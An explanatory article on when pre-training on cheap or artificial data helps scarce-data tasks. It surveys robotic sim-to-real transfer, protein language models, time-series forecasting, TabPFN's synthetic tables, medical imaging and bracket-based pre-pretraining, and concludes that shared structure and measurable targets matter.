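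Handling objects is harder to simulate. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, a grip that holds in the simulator can slip in reality. Cloth, food and liquids also change shape in ways that take a lot of computation to simulate. The hand in the hammering experiment learned an awkward grip partly because the simulated friction was inaccurate. Practice can make such errors more harmful, since reinforcement learning rewards anything that works in the simulator, including tricks that exploit its errors. The resulting loss of performance on a real robot is called the sim-to-real gap.

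### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization is one way to cope with an inaccurate simulator. If the developers don't know how slippery a cube is, they vary its friction between simulated attempts, along with its weight, its size and the delay before a motor responds. A model that succeeds across the whole range should also cope with the real cube, as long as the real values fall within that range. Randomizing lighting and backgrounds also narrowed the transfer gap in Mikami and colleagues' image experiments.

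In 2019, OpenAI used simulated practice to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The hand practised for the equivalent of 13,000 years, and the simulation became more varied as it improved. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand had to learn only how to turn them without dropping the cube. The physical hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. The experiment showed that finger skills learned in simulation can transfer to a real robot, but all that practice produced only one skill, with one object, and the skill was unreliable.

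The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) varied the surroundings much more. Its researchers generated robot movements in 94,200 simulated environments, with an average of less than four minutes in each. The total of 5,704 hours is about 1.6 times that of the largest open collection of teleoperated recordings. A program produced the movements without a human demonstrator, and the model learned by imitating them rather than by trial and error.

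A real robot controlled by this model could do several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers limited the work to rigid objects and objects with joints, such as doors, because simulators represent these well enough. The open problems they list are fitting a peg into a hole, handling cloth, rope or food, and tasks that depend on how liquids or grains move. The work leaves out much of what people want a household robot to do, including folding laundry.

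Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told the newsletter Understanding AI that enough variety in simulation could overcome the gap. Deepak Pathak of Skild made a similar argument in August 2026 for models that practise with many robot bodies as well as in many places. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic. Variety helps only if the simulator can represent the relevant physics. If it models a towel as a rigid sheet, for example, varying the friction won't teach a robot how the towel folds.

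### Correcting the simulator with real data

Another approach is to measure the simulator's mistakes and correct them. In 2025 Tairan He and colleagues described ASAP, a method for teaching agile movements to a humanoid robot. They trained the robot in simulation, recorded what happened when it tried the same movements in reality, and trained a second network to correct for the difference. The robot then practised again in the corrected simulator. This required some real recordings, but far fewer than learning entirely in reality would have. The method is better suited to correcting a simulation of the robot's own body, which changes little from day to day, than one of a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects.

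Developers can also start with human demonstrations and finish with practice on real robots. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that π*0.6, a model trained this way, completed more than twice as many attempts per hour on some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and failed about half as often. The model learned from its own attempts and from people who took over when it went wrong. People also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the feedback wasn't fully automatic.

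The company is now collecting this kind of experience at a chocolate factory near its offices, according to Construction Physics. Training on real work avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but packing chocolates is as repetitive as sorting packages.

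## Has cheap pre-training helped other fields with little data?

Biologists, doctors and lenders have the same problem as roboticists, because the data they most need is expensive to produce. Many of them have also tried pre-training on cheap data, and they can usually check the results faster because they don't have to reset a robot between trials.

### Protein sequences

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. They have billions of these strings. In *ESM Cambrian*, the research organisation Biohub describes training its ESMC models on 6.2 trillion tokens from about 2.5 billion groups of similar proteins.

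Laboratory measurements are much scarcer. To learn how mutations affect a protein, biologists make many altered versions and test each one, for example by measuring how well cells grow with it. The standard benchmark, ProteinGym, collects the results of these experiments.

A protein language model learns by filling in amino acids that its developers have hidden. It can then rate a mutation without any laboratory data:

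score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original a probability of 0.6 and the replacement 0.003, the score is −5.3. A strongly negative score means the replacement is rare in similar places in nature, so the mutation is probably harmful.

In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues ran 370 experiments and found that almost all tasks benefited from pre-training on sequences. But most tasks did not improve further with more pre-training.

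Larger models don't reliably help either. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, report the same pattern for mutation scores in three families of models:

| Family | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million parameters | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

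A protein model can be too small or too large to predict the effects of mutations well, as results for the protein PTEN show. About 20% of PTEN mutations are harmful in experiments. The smallest ESM2 model, with 8 million parameters, scored nearly all mutations as harmless, and the largest scored most of them as harmful. Both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects on cell growth, while those of a model with 150 million parameters reached 0.55. The largest model predicted the natural sequence so well that it gave almost all the probability to the original amino acid at every position, so it scored changes as harmful. Across 154 experiments, the scores were most accurate when a model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 30%.

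Larger models are still better at predicting a protein's shape. Biohub reports that its ESMC models got steadily better with size at identifying which parts of a protein touch each other, up to the largest model, with 6 billion parameters. It has since released ESMFold2, which adds a structure predictor to ESMC. Latent Space's *ESM* points out that the training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an earlier Google DeepMind system, as well as the scarce laboratory structures.

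Results on mutations also conflict somewhat. *ProtLingo* (2026) found that, of the models it tested, larger conventional ones generally scored highest. Both results could be right if most of those models were smaller than the size at which the decline begins.

In protein modeling, adding a different kind of data has often worked better than adding parameters. The review *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026) notes that simple methods combining related sequences with 3D structures outperform models with billions of parameters. It also suggests that text was different because people have already discussed almost any reasonable problem online, with examples, so a language model sees examples of its future tasks during pre-training. Protein sequences don't come with measurements of how strongly the proteins bind to a drug.

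### Forecasting

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales. Forecasting means predicting the next values in the list, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Several teams therefore adapted language models to forecasting, hoping that what the models had learned from text would help.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three of these systems or replaced it with a small component trained from scratch. The forecasts usually improved. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, a version without the language model beat the original in all 26 comparisons for one system, 22 for another and 19 for the third. Pre-trained language models also did no better than the same networks trained from scratch, even with little training data.

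Pre-training on other time series has worked better. In 2024 Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues at Amazon released Chronos, which uses a language model's design but trains on real and artificial time series. On datasets left out of its training, Chronos was about as accurate as models trained specifically on those datasets. Starting its training from a language model's parameters led to a higher final training loss than starting from random ones.

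Pre-training on artificial data can also work. In 2025 Shi Bin Hoo and colleagues built a forecaster from TabPFN, a model for tables that had trained only on artificial data. It matched the largest Chronos model with one sixty-fifth as many parameters.

### Invented tables

Suppose a bank has records of 800 past loans, listing each customer's income, debts and whether they repaid. The usual way to predict repayment is to fit a set of decision trees to those 800 records alone. It is hard to see how training on another table, such as one of melting points, could help, because melting points have nothing to do with incomes.

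TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns from tables that a program has made up:

1. The program draws a random structural causal model, which is a network of variables in which some affect others.
2. It generates rows of data from the network and picks one column as the answer.
3. TabPFN receives some rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the rest.
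4. Training makes the correct answers more probable, and the program moves on to a new table.

*TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of artificial tables at about 130 million. In effect, the model learns to estimate

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, rule) × p(rule | D)

where D is the user's table, x is a new row and y is the answer. The sum covers every rule that could have produced the table, and gives more weight to rules that fit it well. Calculating this exactly is usually impossible, so the network learns to approximate the result in one step. The bank puts its 800 rows in the model's input, and the parameters don't change.

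In the *Nature* paper, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier classification methods tuned for four hours. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes it as better than tree-based methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Chemists have since applied it to explosives and similar materials. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that TabPFN needed no fine-tuning and made its predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular tree-based method.

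The original version could handle only 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). A later model of the same kind, TabICL, can handle 500,000 rows.

Making the artificial tables varied enough is the harder problem. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews several successors and concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. Real data still helps. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) describes a version that was trained on artificial tables and then on real ones, and that did better than its predecessor on 29 small datasets.

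TabPFN's designers built their knowledge of tables into the program that generates its training data, for instance that columns often depend on one another and that measurements contain noise. TabPFN therefore doesn't show that a model can learn about the world from nothing. Its training data is easy to generate because people could describe the general form of the problem in a program, which nobody can yet do for the way a towel folds.

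### Medical images

Hospitals have plenty of images. *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* cites a figure of more than 4.2 billion radiological examinations a year worldwide. But hospitals lack labels, because a specialist has to examine each image and privacy rules restrict sharing. Developers therefore often start with a network trained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs.

The benefit of pre-training can be small. In 2019 Maithra Raghu and colleagues compared networks with and without ImageNet pre-training on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. With a large set of labelled images, pre-training made little difference. With 5,000 retinal images, it improved a large standard network by about two percentage points, but much smaller networks trained from scratch did nearly as well.

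Pre-training on medical images looks more useful. The review *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* describes a model pre-trained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. The model matched conventionally trained ones on several tasks with far fewer labels.

Rare cancers are a harder test because a hospital may have only a few examples. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports an experiment on sarcomas, a group of rare tumours, with one to eight microscope slides per diagnosis. Every model pre-trained on pathology images outperformed ResNet50, a general-purpose image network. One of them, TITAN, did well with a single slide per diagnosis, while the others needed more. ResNet50 is usually pre-trained on ImageNet photographs. If it was here, the result shows the benefit of pre-training on images closely related to the task, and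 the advantage over no pre-training could be larger.

The specialised model isn't always necessary. Trinh, Ibrahim and colleagues got strong results on rare eye diseases with limited data, both from the pre-trained retinal model and from ordinary ResNet networks (*Classification of Inherited Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence Models*).

More pre-training data doesn't guarantee a better model either. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.74 between a model's results and the size or variety of its pre-training data, but most were not statistically significant. One of the two significant correlations was with the variety of tissues. A model trained on 1.17 million captioned images performed about as well as one trained on 3.1 million whole slides without captions.

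### Brackets before English

If a model can learn about real tables from invented ones, perhaps it can learn something about language from data that isn't language. Researchers have tested this by training models on such data before ordinary pre-training.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters first on strings of brackets such as ([{])}, then on English web pages. Every bracket that opens in these strings must later close, although pairs may cross. English has similar long-distance links, for example between a subject and a verb several words later. The model needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model trained without brackets (1.10 billion, brackets included, instead of 1.63 billion), and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

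The matching rule itself seems to have mattered. In smaller models, random strings and repeating strings such as 123123 both raised the final loss. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the brackets, but without the matching rule, helped less than the brackets themselves. Training on too many brackets was also harmful.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of coloured cells instead of brackets. At each step, every cell changes according to a rule based on its neighbours. Each sequence has a different random rule, which the model has to work out from the earlier steps. Training on 164 million tokens of these patterns improved later text prediction by up to 6%, measured by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). An extra stage with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less. Simpler patterns worked best for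 computer code, and more complex ones for web text.

These gains turned out to be fragile. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reproduced one of them, an improvement of 5.4%, and then changed the scale of some of the model's random starting values. This change improved the model trained without the extra stage by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models disappeared.

With a well-chosen start, training on brackets and cell patterns still helped when only 50 million or 100 million tokens of English were available. The benefit disappeared at 1 billion tokens, and it required extra computation. When every model had the same computing budget, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of English gave a lower loss than spending part of the budget on artificial data. This may be partly because the models began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as training on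 English started.

Other replication attempts have had mixed results. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes that *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reproduced the bracket result under the original conditions but not consistently across model sizes and languages. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and reports gains on some benchmarks but doesn't claim a lower loss.

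### How closely related must the cheap data be?

Unrelated data can teach a model general skills, such as keeping track of what has been opened but not yet closed, or working out a rule from examples. The bracket experiments suggest that these skills modestly reduce the amount of text a model needs for training, and that it soon learns them from the text anyway. A billion tokens is very little for English but more than many languages have.

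Specific knowledge has to come from data much closer to the task. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins. With the full data, increasing the model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins by 0.196. Without viral proteins in the training data, the same increase in size raised it by only 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the gain. Viral proteins use the same 20 amino acids and obey the same chemistry as other proteins, but training on many millions of other proteins didn't make up for leaving them out.

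*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) reports an even stricter test. The researchers consistently swapped the letters that stand for amino acids, as in a simple substitution cipher, which kept every pattern in the sequence intact. The swap doesn't affect a simple statistical method that compares related proteins. On ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, one ESM2 model had been more than twice as precise as such a method at finding which parts touch, but after the swap it was less precise than the statistical method. Larger models did no better. ESM2 had apparently learned a lot about particular amino acids, but not a general way to find structure in an unfamiliar code.

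This also helps explain the forecasting results. Text and sales figures are both sequences, but most of what a model learns from text is about particular words, which sales figures don't contain.

### What separates success from failure

The cases where cheap pre-training worked have **shared structure**, where something the model must learn to predict the cheap data is also useful for the target. More data doesn't make up for a lack of shared structure, and trillions of tokens of text helped forecasting less than artificial data did. However, Barnett's result for the cat genome suggests that a small transfer gap doesn't prove shared structure.

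Developers also need a **target they can measure**, or they won't notice when pre-training stops helping. The larger protein models had better training loss, and only laboratory experiments showed that they had become worse at scoring mutations. Even a good benchmark can hide problems. Carlin admires the ProteinGym benchmark but points out that people usually report one average over very different kinds of experiment. Proof checkers give formal mathematics an unusually good measure, but medicine often has a poor one. The review of corneal disease found no publicly available, independently tested model pre-trained specifically on images of the cornea's inner cell layer, and says that building one would require shared archives that don't yet exist. It also warns that a model can transfer one camera's quirks as efficiently as anything useful.

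Finally, a model needs **enough target data to connect the cheap data to the target task**, though the amount can be small. TITAN needed one slide per diagnosis, and translation depends on the tiny share of text that contains both languages. A little target data can also help as much as a great deal of cheap data. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* describes models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. More sequences generally helped, though not every year. arogozhnikov reads the study as showing that laboratory measurements for one protein family could replace a decade of collecting sequences.

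Target data can also change whether a larger model helps. ProGen3's mutation scores often peaked at around 3 billion parameters when the models were trained only on sequences. After further training on laboratory measurements, the scores usually kept improving with model size, according to arogozhnikov.
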